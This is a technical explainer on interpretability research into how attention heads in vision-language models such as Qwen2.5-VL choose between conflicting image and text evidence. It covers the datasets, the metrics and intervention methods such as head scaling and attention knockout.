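# Finding and steering the attention heads that decide whether a multimodal model follows image or text

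## Modality following and what an attention head does

A multimodal language model takes images and text together and answers in text. The image and text can conflict, as when a photograph shows two people on a bench and its caption describes three. If a user asks how many people there are according to the image, the correct answer is "two". Models sometimes answer "three", usually because they follow the caption even though they have also encoded what the photograph shows. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models conflicting pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Most wrong answers matched the source the model had not been asked about, and simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recover both the picture's label and the caption's.

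Since 2025, several research groups have traced much of this selection between image and text to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the input to another. They have tested the claim by switching those heads off or amplifying their output.

### Obeying an instruction and agreeing with a source

Researchers use the term "modality following" for two different things. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ability to answer from the source that the user's instruction names. Its prompts include explicit instructions such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content." *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whichever source the model's answer matches, and its prompts don't tell the model which source to follow. If an image shows a blue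 car and the text describes it as red, a model that answers "red" has followed the text. The paper reports the share of text-matching answers among those that match either source. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also classifies outputs as text-following or image-following by the model's answer.

The two usages can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose the instruction names the image on half of the test items and the text on the other half. A model that always answers from the image agrees with the image 100% of the time but obeys the instruction only 50% of the time. A perfectly obedient model agrees with each source on half of the items, and so does a model that picks a source by coin flip. An even split between the sources therefore gives almost no information about obedience.

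A head that always pushes towards the image's answer has the same problem. It helps with the bench question but hurts when the user asks about the caption. From here on, modality following means obeying the instruction, and modality preference means favouring one source regardless of the instruction.

### How an image becomes tokens

All three groups named above ran experiments on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, and its 7-billion-parameter version is a good example. It is a decoder-only model, in which one stack of transformer layers reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, so an image has to be part of that same sequence.

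In the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how the model converts an image into tokens. The model resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. A two-layer network then merges every four neighbouring patch vectors into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as a text token's vector. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, the figure that *VTCBench* (2025) also gives. After that step the image has no separate channel. The patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token's embedding, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes.

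For the bench question, the sequence might be the photograph, the caption, the question with its instruction, and then the answer. The order matters because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Caption tokens can therefore use information from the photograph, but not the reverse. Instruction tokens come after the photograph and caption, so they can use information from both.

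### What one head adds

At every position $i$ the model keeps a running vector $h_i$, the residual stream. Layer $l$ updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $A$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $F$ is the output of its MLP, a feed-forward network. The formula leaves out some rescaling. The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the photograph contributes to the answer has to pass through attention heads. That makes heads a good place to start the search, but it doesn't show that the selection happens there, since an MLP can strengthen or weaken what a head delivers.

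The attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. In the notation of *Instruction Anchor*, head $j$ in layer $l$ adds

$$\text{Head}_i^{l,j} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i^{l,j}\,(K^{l,j})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_i\right) V^{l,j}\, W_O^{l,j}$$

The head computes a query vector $q$ for the position that is reading and a key vector for every position it might read from. The dot product of the query and a key is the score for that pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of these vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the mask $M$ sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax turns the scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, so the queries and keys determine how much the head reads from each position. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors $V$, one per position, and the output projection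 $W_O$ converts the average (128 numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B) into a vector of 3,584 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Each attention head has its own output, although in practice the software joins the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) explain in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that this is exactly equivalent to cutting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's result by its slice and adding up the products. An experimenter can therefore scale one head without scaling the others in its layer.

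Qwen2.5-VL uses grouped-query attention (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026), in which several heads share keys and values. In the 7B version, each layer has 28 heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Rescaling a shared value vector therefore changes all seven heads. An edit meant for only one head has to come later, on that head's own weighted average of the values or on its output.

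The Qwen Team's table lists 28 layers, a vector length of 3,584 and a head size of 128, which gives 28 heads per layer (3,584 / 128) and 784 in all. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives the same total. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues switch off 40 heads, or 5.1% of the model's total, which they describe as "around 5%". InternVL3-8B, their other main test model, also has 784 heads because it uses the same Qwen2.5-7B language backbone, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, of which 40 would be 3.5%.

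### The logit lens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual vector from a middle layer, as though the model stopped there. Yu and colleagues credit the idea to a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist.

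In an invented example for the bench question, the vector at layer 10 scores "two" at 9.0 and "three" at 9.2, and the vector at layer 24 scores them at 15 and 11. The margin in favour of the image rises from −0.2 to 4, so something between those layers changed it. Because each layer works by addition, the lens also works on the output of a single head. Yu and colleagues multiply a head's output by the rows for two rival answers and subtract one score from the other to estimate roughly how far that head alone pushes towards either answer.

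The lens can mislead because the middle layers aren't trained to produce vectors that the final matrix can decode. A low score may only mean that the information is there in another form. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues found that intermediate vectors often decode into Chinese words, so they score each answer by the best of up to ten English and Chinese synonyms, using only the first token of longer answers. Even when the lens decodes a vector well, it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses that information.

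### Why researchers intervene

Researchers test whether a head affects the answer by changing its output. They run the model on the bench prompt, then run it again with the same weights and input but multiply one head's output by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 0 removes the head's contribution, 3 triples it, and a negative factor reverses its direction. The rest of the network recomputes from the altered vector. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any change in the answer comes from the edit.

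An attention map, the table of softmax weights, can't support that conclusion. A head may put 80% of its weight on the photograph and still make no difference to the count, because the values it averages there carry colour or background, or because later layers don't use the direction it writes in. The choice of measure also changes the findings. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a study of how models trace answers back to passages and pictures in long documents, ranked heads by their mean attention and by a second measure, CMA. Ranking by mean attention tended to favour heads that concentrate on one modality, while ranking by CMA showed more overlap between the heads for text and the heads for images.

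Intervening on a head can show that it matters for these prompts at this strength of edit, but not what the head is for. Multiplying a head's output by ten may also produce vectors unlike any that later layers received in training, and that general disturbance could be what changes the answer. Researchers usually check for this by applying the same edit to randomly chosen heads. An edit can also act on the attention scores instead of the output. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) shifts the scores inside the softmax towards one source's tokens, which changes how much the head attends to each token.

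### Forerunners in text-only models

Before the method was used on images, Yu and colleagues used it on text-only models to study conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned in training. For example, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the lens to single heads in Pythia-1.4b, which has 384, and found "memory heads" that favour Warsaw and "in-context heads" that favour London.

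They then scaled one memory head by a negative factor across 62,992 such prompts. Answers that repeated the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Increasing memorised answers was much harder, and amplifying the same head raised them only to 50%.

That is a large effect for one head out of 384, but it doesn't make clear what the head does. Its weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same edit to COUNTERFACT, a set of facts from many domains, answers of both kinds became rarer and invalid ones more common. The edit also changed how the model phrased its replies. The number of outputs beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the latter went on to give the prompt's city. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that turning the head down makes the model copy the prompt. If they are right,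 the edit made the model copy without weighing one fact against another.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found similar opposing heads in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and removed the ones that worked against the source they wanted the model to follow. They first ranked heads by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each head, but switched to path patching because a head's gradient also reflects the influence of other heads. They ran the model on the normal prompt and on a version with the false capital blanked out. Then they repeated the normal run, replacing one head's output with its output from the blanked version and freezing every other head at its normal output. The resulting change in the answer's score measures that head's effect.

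Pruning worked better when heads were ranked by path patching than by gradients. On the capitals task, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 59.2% of the time without edits, 72.4% after pruning by gradients and 97.9% after pruning by path patching. Averaged over eight models, pruning raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning the opposite heads raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

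Jin and colleagues ranked the heads using only capitals, tested them on other relations too, and conclude that the heads are universal, but their results are more mixed. In GPT-2 XL, pruning for memory reached 74.4% on official languages but raised another relation from 37.2% to only 50.9%. They also state that they did not examine how pruning affects the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues address this gap in *Instruction Anchor* by testing on general benchmarks.

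In both studies, the experimenters chose the winning source by editing the model, not by instructing it in the prompt. Instructions would not have helped much. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, its rate of memorised answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. The experimenters were unlikely to find heads that respond to instructions about sources in such a model. Hua and colleagues, who credit the work of Yu and colleagues as their inspiration (Pavlick is an author of both papers), applied head scaling to image-caption pairs, with prompts that name the source to follow. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found heads that always favour one modality, as the text-only work would suggest, and others that favour whichever source the prompt asks for.

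## Building the conflicts and measuring which source wins

The prompts in a study limit which heads it can find. If every prompt asks about the image, a head that follows the instruction and a head that always favours the image have the same effect on the answer. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using prompts that ask about the text. If their measure of which source won is poor, they will also credit heads with changes unrelated to the choice between image and text.

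### Four kinds of conflict

Studies of whether a model obeys instructions use prompts that name the source to follow. Hua and colleagues ask the model either what the caption says or what is in the image, and Zhang and colleagues in *Instruction Anchor* attach an instruction to each item. Every item then has a correct answer, and experimenters can show the same image and text twice with opposite instructions.

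Preference studies, such as Zhang and colleagues' *When Modalities Conflict*, do not specify whether the model should follow the image or the text, so neither answer is wrong and the result measures only preference.

A question can also contain a false premise, such as asking what colour the dog's collar is when the photograph has no dog. The model should reject the premise. *Beyond Modality Preference* credits Zongmeng Zhang and colleagues with showing that conflicts between a question and an image can induce hallucinations, answers that describe things the image doesn't show. False-premise questions test whether the model checks the question against the image. They are less useful for finding heads that choose between sources, because the correct reply ("there is no dog") has no single rival word to compare it with.

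Finally, an image can contradict what the model memorised in training, as a photograph of a blue banana would. The competing answer then comes from the weights rather than the prompt, as in the text-only studies of capitals, so an experimenter first has to establish the model's own answer. For *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim asked each model the same multiple-choice question five times without any evidence and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as a picture of that text, so their results don't cover photographs of objects.

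### The datasets

The table gives one example from each of the main datasets. The sizes and examples for MC², CLASH, MMCD and CorrelationQA come from *Beyond Modality Preference*, which uses all four.

| Dataset | Items | Example question | Image supports | Text supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC² | 2,000 | What is the dark-haired person doing? | Running | Standing still |
| CLASH (test set) | 1,289 | What is in the basket on the bathroom counter? | Flowers | Fruit |
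| MMCD | 5,600 | What colour is the star? | Black | Green |
| CorrelationQA | 5,540 | What is it? | Zebra | Giraffe |
| Mismatched labels of Hua and colleagues | About 30,000 in five test sets | What is in the image? | Dog | Cat |

MC² and CLASH both use photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, but CLASH pairs each photograph with a one-line caption and MC² uses a paragraph. In the MC² example above, the paragraph explicitly denies the image's answer by saying that the man is planning tactics "instead of being in motion". A denial like that may make the model more likely to follow the text than a caption that just mentions fruit would.

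MMCD is synthetic, with five shapes, eight colours and captions such as "an image of a green star". CorrelationQA differs from the others because its text describes the answer without naming it. The text might describe a tall African mammal with a long neck, for example, and the model has to combine that with its own knowledge to answer "giraffe". The text's answer counts as correct, and the picture is a distraction. The benchmark originally had no answers for the images, so *Beyond Modality Preference* uses ones from GPT-4.1-mini.

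CLEVR-CONFLICT, from *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, takes its name from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Zhang and colleagues also built conflicts from CLEVR scenes. One pairs an image of a cyan rubber sphere with text stating that the cyan rubber object is a cylinder.

Hua and colleagues made their conflicts from five existing image-recognition datasets by pairing each picture with a caption that contains a random wrong label. The test sets range from 2,486 pictures (Pascal VOC) to 10,000 (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Their prompts also list five possible answers, which always include both the picture's label and the caption's, so the caption's answer appears twice in the text and the picture's only once. A head that copies repeated words would favour the caption on these prompts even if it played no part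 in choosing a source.

### Deciding which source an answer came from

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, the model writes a short reply and a program searches it for the two reference answers, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. If exactly one appears, the reply counts for that source. If neither appears, or both do, as in "black in the picture but green in the caption", GPT-4o-mini judges the reply against each reference separately.

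Studies of attention heads also need a score taken from inside the model before it writes a reply. That score depends on particular tokens, so it is more sensitive to wording. A model that is about to answer "jogging" may give "running" a low score even though it is following the image.

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues deal with this by using a dictionary of up to ten English and Chinese forms for each answer. The English candidates came from WordNet, a database of related words. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rejected those that didn't fit the question and supplied the Chinese ones. GPT-4o-mini and three students then checked the candidates, and a form remained only if all three students accepted it.

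When the researchers averaged the logits of an answer's forms instead of taking the highest, the heads they found had a much weaker effect on the model's behaviour. But taking the maximum favours answers with more listed forms, since an answer with ten forms has more chances to score highly than one with four. A study that uses dictionaries should check that its results hold when both answers have the same number of forms.

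Scoring only the first token of each form causes further problems. "Standing still" and "standing up" start with the same token, so the score can't separate them. Hua and colleagues remove such items when they sample examples for testing heads. The first token can also be a fragment shared by many words, as in their example of "Frog", which may begin with a token for "F" alone. In Chinese, many unrelated words can begin with the same character. If the model opens with "The man is", its first token doesn't show which source it followed. This is one reason to ask for a single word or phrase. Scaling a head can also change the opening words, as it did in the capitals experiment by Yu and colleagues.

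### Modality following ratio and answer margin

The modality following ratio (MFR) is the share of test items on which the model answers from the source that the instruction names:

$$\text{MFR} = \frac{\text{number of answers that match the named source}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Studies should report results separately for prompts that tell the model to use the image and prompts that tell it to use the text, because one overall figure can hide a bias toward one source. In the MMCD tests in *Beyond Modality Preference*, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model, gave the image's answer 94.14% of the time when told to use the image, but gave the text's answer only 14.41% of the time when told to use the text. The two conditions have equally many items, so the overall MFR is (94.14 + 14.41) / 2 = 54.3%, barely above the 50% that a model would get by always answering from the image.

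MFR counts an answer that matches neither source as a failure. The text-following ratio in *When Modalities Conflict* excludes such answers, which can change the result a lot. With no source named, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the text's answer on 51.19% of CorrelationQA items and the image's answer on 20.11%. If no reply counted for both, the model followed the text on 51% of all items but on 72% of the items where its answer matched either source. If editing a head garbled half of the replies, the 51% could fall by half while the 72% stayed the same.

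Both ratios register a change only when the answer flips, and most single heads are too weak to flip many answers. *Beyond Modality Preference* therefore ranks heads by an answer margin, the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta = \log p(y^{v}) - \log p(y^{t})$$

Here $y^v$ is the answer that the image supports and $y^t$ is the answer that the text supports. Suppose the model gives "black" a probability of 0.30 and "green" 0.60. The margin is log(0.30 / 0.60) = −0.69, which favours the text. If scaling one head changes the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.46, the margin rises to −0.04. The model still answers "green", so MFR stays the same, but the margin shows that the edit removed almost all of the text's lead.

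The margin depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.006 also give −0.69, although a model that assigned them would probably output something else. Answers of different lengths are also hard to compare, because a phrase's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each extra token can only lower it.

Margins from different papers can't be compared directly. The margin above is always image minus text. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues subtract the competing source's score from the target's, so the sign of the margin above has to change to match theirs when the text is the target. Their scores are also logit-lens readings at the instruction tokens rather than final probabilities.

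### Accuracy on each source alone

Giving the text's answer shows a preference only if the model could also have answered from the image. Researchers check this by running the model with each source alone. *Beyond Modality Preference* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 84.35% of MC² items right from the image alone and 87.30% from the text alone. When the two sources conflict, it gives the image's answer 32.70% of the time and the text's answer 55.25% of the time. Failure to read the image can explain only a small part of the drop from 84.35% to 32.70%. However, the model gets roughly one item in six wrong from the image alone, and its answers to those items under conflict are weak evidence of preference.

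A misreading can also remove the conflict. If the model sees the black star as green, its reading of the image matches the caption. *Beyond Modality Preference* and *When Modalities Conflict* therefore both define a conflict by the model's own predictions from each source alone, not by the dataset's labels.

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues keep only the items that a model answers correctly from each source alone. This filter is sensible, but it leaves each model with a different set of items, so a difference between two models may partly reflect their different items. The filter also doesn't distinguish confident correct answers from lucky ones.

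### Preference is not a fixed trait

The next table shows how often four models in *Beyond Modality Preference* gave the image's answer and the text's answer when the prompt did not name a source. Each cell gives the image percentage first, then the text percentage, both rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93 / 7 | 47 / 42 | 67 / 28 | 20 / 51 |
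| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 / 93 | 33 / 55 | 51 / 45 | 22 / 47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98 / 2 | 33 / 55 | 46 / 50 | 18 / 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37 / 63 | 30 / 57 | 62 / 33 | 18 / 49 |

On MMCD, the two Qwen models have almost exactly opposite preferences. On CorrelationQA, all four models favour the text at similar rates. LLaVA-OneVision-7B favours the image on MMCD and the text on MC², so its apparent preference depends on which dataset is used to test it.

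CLEVR-CONFLICT seems to show an even sharper reversal. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-VL follows the image on 80.7% of CLEVR-CONFLICT items, while LLaVA-v1.6 does so on 9.2%. On MMCD, which also consists of simple shapes, the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 6.88%. But the 80.7% is given without a model size, and Qwen2.5-VL comes in several sizes, so the two Qwen figures may come from different models.

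The argument holds even without that pair of numbers. In the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone ranges from 7% on MMCD to 51% on CLASH. Hua and colleagues also used the 7B version and found a similar spread when the prompt asked about the image. The model answered correctly on 91.7% of conflicts made from Pascal VOC but only 34.5% of those from CIFAR-10.

The form of the prompt can also change which source wins. When *Beyond Modality Preference* asked models to reason step by step, image-following on MMCD fell from 93.07% to 37.88% in Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 6.88% to 79.14% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-OneVision-7B stayed at about 97%, but it may have ignored the request, since its replies to the same kind of prompt on MC² averaged fewer than three tokens.

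The order of the sources can reverse a model's preference. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* puts a text passage and an image of another passage in conflict with each other and with the model's memory. On ConflictQA, a question-answering dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the image about 16% of the time when the image came first and about 87% when the text came first, counting only cases in which it consistently followed one of the two passages. On a second dataset, NQ-Swap, the order made almost no difference to this model. Eight of the 13 models tested reversed their overall preference on ConflictQA, and six did on NQ-Swap.

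### Blurring the image

The quality of the evidence also affects which source the model follows. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered the MC² questions under Gaussian blur with radii of 2, 5 and 10 pixels.

| Image | Correct from image alone | Image's answer under conflict | Text's answer under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.40 | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| Radius 2 | 84.10 | 40.00 | 49.25 |
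| Radius 5 | 77.35 | 14.10 | 73.95 |
| Radius 10 | 65.10 | 3.20 | 84.65 |

At the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never gave the image's answer when the text contradicted it. The slightest blur barely affected image-only accuracy, yet it turned a small lead for the image into a lead for the text. Checking accuracy on each source alone is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a model may answer correctly from a blurred picture and still switch to the text's answer when a clear sentence contradicts the picture.

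### Separating uncertainty from preference

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang and colleagues explain such shifts by how uncertain the model is about each source on a given item and which source it favours when the uncertainties are equal. They tested this on 400 groups of coloured shapes, varying the difficulty of the image and the text separately. Each group has three texts and 14 pictures, which range from a single large shape to a tiny one among 70 distractors. The easiest text states the wrong colour directly, and the hardest implies it, for example by saying that the square has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

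They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities when it sees one source alone:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. With $H^{(t)}$ for the text and $H^{(v)}$ for the image, relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}$$

If the text has an entropy of 0.2 and the image 0.6, the result is −1, so the model is more certain about the text. In all six models the researchers tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this number rose. A model's balance point is the value at which it follows each source half the time, and the researchers take this as its inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 leans towards images, because it follows the text half the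 time only when the text's entropy is a third of the image's.

Ranking models by how often they follow the image can give the opposite order from ranking them by balance point. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL on the coloured shapes, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, which indicates a stronger lean towards images. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen2-VL read these pictures well, so the image was the easier source for more of its items.

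The steady decline also appeared on their CLEVR conflicts and on four kinds of question from MC², but the balance points moved considerably from one dataset to another. The researchers interpret these shifts as preferences for particular kinds of data, but "inherent" is a strong word for something that changes with the test set. A weakness of the measure is that it divides by the total entropy, so entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same result as 0.5 and 1.5, even though the model is nearly certain of both sources in the first case.

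The blur results fit this account because blurring should raise the image's entropy well before it makes most answers wrong, but that experiment did not measure entropy. Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the model's leading answer, which switched between the two sources more often near the balance point. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times per item on average near that point and 0.71 times elsewhere.

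### What this means for a search for heads

Suppose a researcher searches for heads using items with clear captions and difficult pictures. Heads that carry the caption's answer will have large effects on the margin because the model can easily extract that answer. The researcher might conclude that these heads make the model favor text over image, when they only pass on the text's content. The same search on items with clear pictures and puzzling texts could produce a different list of heads.

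Selecting items by outcome can cause the same problem. The main analysis in *Instruction Anchor* uses items on which the model obeyed the instruction. If Zhang and colleagues are right about uncertainty, these will include more items with easy texts under a text instruction and more with easy images under an image instruction. Some of the difference between the heads found for the two tasks could then come from the items.

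The simplest remedy is to use every image-text pair twice, once with each instruction, and to keep both runs whatever the model answers. The model's uncertainty about each source alone is then the same in both runs, so the difficulty of the sources can't explain why a head pushes towards the image in one run and towards the text in the other. When the prompt names no source, a researcher can instead measure the entropy for each source and compare heads on items with similar relative uncertainty.

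Another useful check is to test the heads on a dataset where the model has a different baseline preference. Hua and colleagues searched for heads in Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, where the model usually follows the prompt, and then tested them on the CIFAR sets, where it usually reports the caption even when the prompt asks about the image. *Beyond Modality Preference* selects heads with ten MC² items and steers with them on the other datasets as well. With only ten items, the average difficulty could easily favor one source, so repeating the selection with ten items that favor the other would be an easy way to test the ranking.

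## Narrowing the search to the tokens and layers where the choice is made

Before ranking heads, researchers find which tokens and layers matter so they don't have to search every head at every position. They also rule out the simpler explanation that the model answered wrongly because it never recognised what was in the picture.

### Checking that the model has read both sources

Hua and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the models' internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, the probes identified both the picture's label and the caption's label very accurately in all four models after the early layers, whichever source the prompt asked about. Another probe distinguished conflicting pairs from consistent ones. Its accuracy peaked later than that of the label probes and was nearly perfect in the final layers, so the models had also encoded whether the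 two labels disagreed.

The researchers then measured which label has more influence on how the vectors are arranged. They grouped the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels, and compared the groups with each set of labels using V-Measure, a score from 0 to 1. If pictures of dogs end up together regardless of their captions, V-Measure is high for the image labels. The researchers then subtracted the other source's score from the score for the target, which is the source the prompt asks about. This gap is positive when the vectors group mainly by the target.

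When the prompt asked about the image, Qwen2.5-VL answered 91.7% of Pascal VOC items correctly, and the gap was 0.567. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 31.4% and the gap was −0.277, which means the vectors still grouped by caption. Across all combinations of model, dataset and requested source, the gap at the last layer correlated with accuracy at r = 0.94.

That correlation is not very surprising, because the model turns its last-layer vectors directly into words, so vectors that are about to produce "dog" should resemble each other. The grouping on Pascal VOC changed with the instruction while the grouping on CIFAR-100 did not, which is more informative. A larger gap also does not always come with higher accuracy. When Hua and colleagues amplified one head and asked for the caption on CUB-Color, a set of bird pictures, the gap grew by 0.046 but accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

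A probe that is accurate on average could still fail on the items that the model gets wrong. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compared successes and failures in ten models, using pictures such as a blue banana, which contradict the model's memory rather than a caption. Probes for the colour were almost equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow", with differences below 0.03. The distance between a model's vectors for a blue banana and a yellow one predicted the outcome barely better than chance (AUC 0.528, where 0.5 is chance). LLaVA-v1.5-7B was the only model whose failures had significantly weaker encoding.

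### Cutting attention between groups of tokens

If the model has both answers available, the next step is to find out how they reach the output. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues use attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from attending to another. For the bench question, a researcher might stop the instruction tokens from attending to the photograph's tokens while leaving every other connection in place.

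The edit uses the mask $M$ from the formula for a head's output. For a position $i$ that reads and a position $j$ that it reads from, the edited mask is

$$\tilde{M}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the pair } (i,j) \text{ is on the route to cut} \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A knockout sets the attention weight between two positions to zero, which increases the weight the reading position gives to the other positions. This matters when those positions include the competing answer.

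Zhang and colleagues apply the edit to all heads in a window of three neighbouring layers, because information blocked at one layer could cross at the next. They move the window through the network and record the effect at each depth. In the first version of the paper, a preprint from February 2026, the formula implies a window of seven layers but the appendix describes three. The researchers report that other window sizes changed the values slightly but not the conclusions.

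### Scoring a cut

To score each cut, Zhang and colleagues compare the probabilities of two answers only, the target modality's answer $y_p$ and the competing answer $y_c$. They rescale the two so that they sum to one:

$$\hat{P}(y_p) = \frac{P(y_p)}{P(y_p) + P(y_c)}$$

Let $\hat{P}$ be these shares in the normal run and $\hat{P}'$ the shares after the cut. The score, which they call normalized signed structural divergence, is

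$$I_{\text{NSSD}} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\hat{P}'(y_p) - \hat{P}(y_p)\right) \cdot D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat{P} \,\|\, \hat{P}'\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two shares have moved, and the score's sign gives the direction. A negative score means that the cut reduced the target's share, so the route had been helping the model follow the instruction. The revised paper uses this convention, but the first version states the opposite one, and confusing the two reverses the interpretation of every result.

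Suppose the instruction asks about the photograph. In the normal run "two" has 80% of the combined probability and "three" has 20%. After the cut, "two" has 40% and "three" has 60%. The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.555 - 0.220 = 0.335$$

The target's share fell, so the score is −0.335 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse move, from 40% to 80%, scores +0.382, so gains and losses of the same size don't cancel exactly.

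Like the answer margin, the score depends only on the two answers' relative probabilities. In this example, their combined probability could have fallen from 0.8 to 0.1 without changing the score, so anyone using this measure should report that total as well.

### Routes into the instruction

Zhang and colleagues first treated all the text as one group. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking direct attention from the answer position to the image had little effect. Blocking attention from the text to the image made the model worse at following the image and better at following the text. Blocking attention from the answer position to the text also did substantial damage. Most of what the image contributes therefore reaches the answer through text positions.

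They then separated the text context from the instruction. Cutting the routes from either the image or the text context into the instruction tokens reduced modality following far more than cutting the routes into the text context or the direct routes to the answer. InternVL3-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers therefore call the instruction tokens "anchors".

This result is partly due to the order of the prompt. The instruction comes after the image and caption, so only the instruction tokens and the tokens after them can reflect a choice that depends on it. If the instruction came first, the image and caption tokens could already take it into account, so a study that uses that order should repeat the cuts.

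Token order can't fully explain where the model chooses between image and text. The prompts also tell the model to answer in a single word or phrase, and in the paper's example that instruction comes last, closest to the answer. If a late position were enough, the model should be at least as likely to make the choice at these format tokens as at the tokens that name the source. Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't make the choice at the format tokens.

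The effect also appears in longer outputs. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to caption photographs from Flickr30k while the prompt included misleading text. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions, weighting distinctive phrases more heavily. Preventing the instruction tokens from attending to the image in layers 14–16 reduced the score from 18.6 to 0.8. These three of the model's 28 layers are evidently critical for getting image information into the caption. But the score doesn't show whether the model changed source and described the misleading text or just produced nonsense.

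Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to test which token positions matter. They ran nine models on the blue banana, but replaced the vectors at one layer with vectors from a run on a yellow banana. Replacing only the last token's vector, the usual method in text-only work, changed the answer from blue to yellow in 0–1% of cases. Replacing the vectors at all positions changed it in 60–84%.

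The instruction tokens can still matter even though replacing only the vectors at text positions changed just 0–2% of answers. After such a replacement, the image tokens still encode the blue banana, and the text tokens can get the colour from them again in later layers, which a knockout prevents. The banana prompts also have no competing caption and no instruction to choose between sources. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the image positions alone achieved only 70% of the full effect, which suggests that some of the colour information had already moved into the text tokens.

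### Reading the choice at the instruction tokens

A knockout shows that information passes through the instruction tokens. It doesn't show whether the choice has been made by the time it leaves them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues apply the logit lens to every instruction token at each layer. For each source they take the highest score that any listed form of its answer reaches at any instruction token:

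$$\Phi_m(H^l) = \max_{i \in \text{instruction}} \; \max_{y \in E_m} \; \text{Logit}(y \mid h_i^l)$$

Here $m$ is the source and $E_m$ is its list of answer forms. The general version averages over the $K$ highest-scoring instruction tokens, but the researchers use $K = 1$ and found that larger values made little difference.

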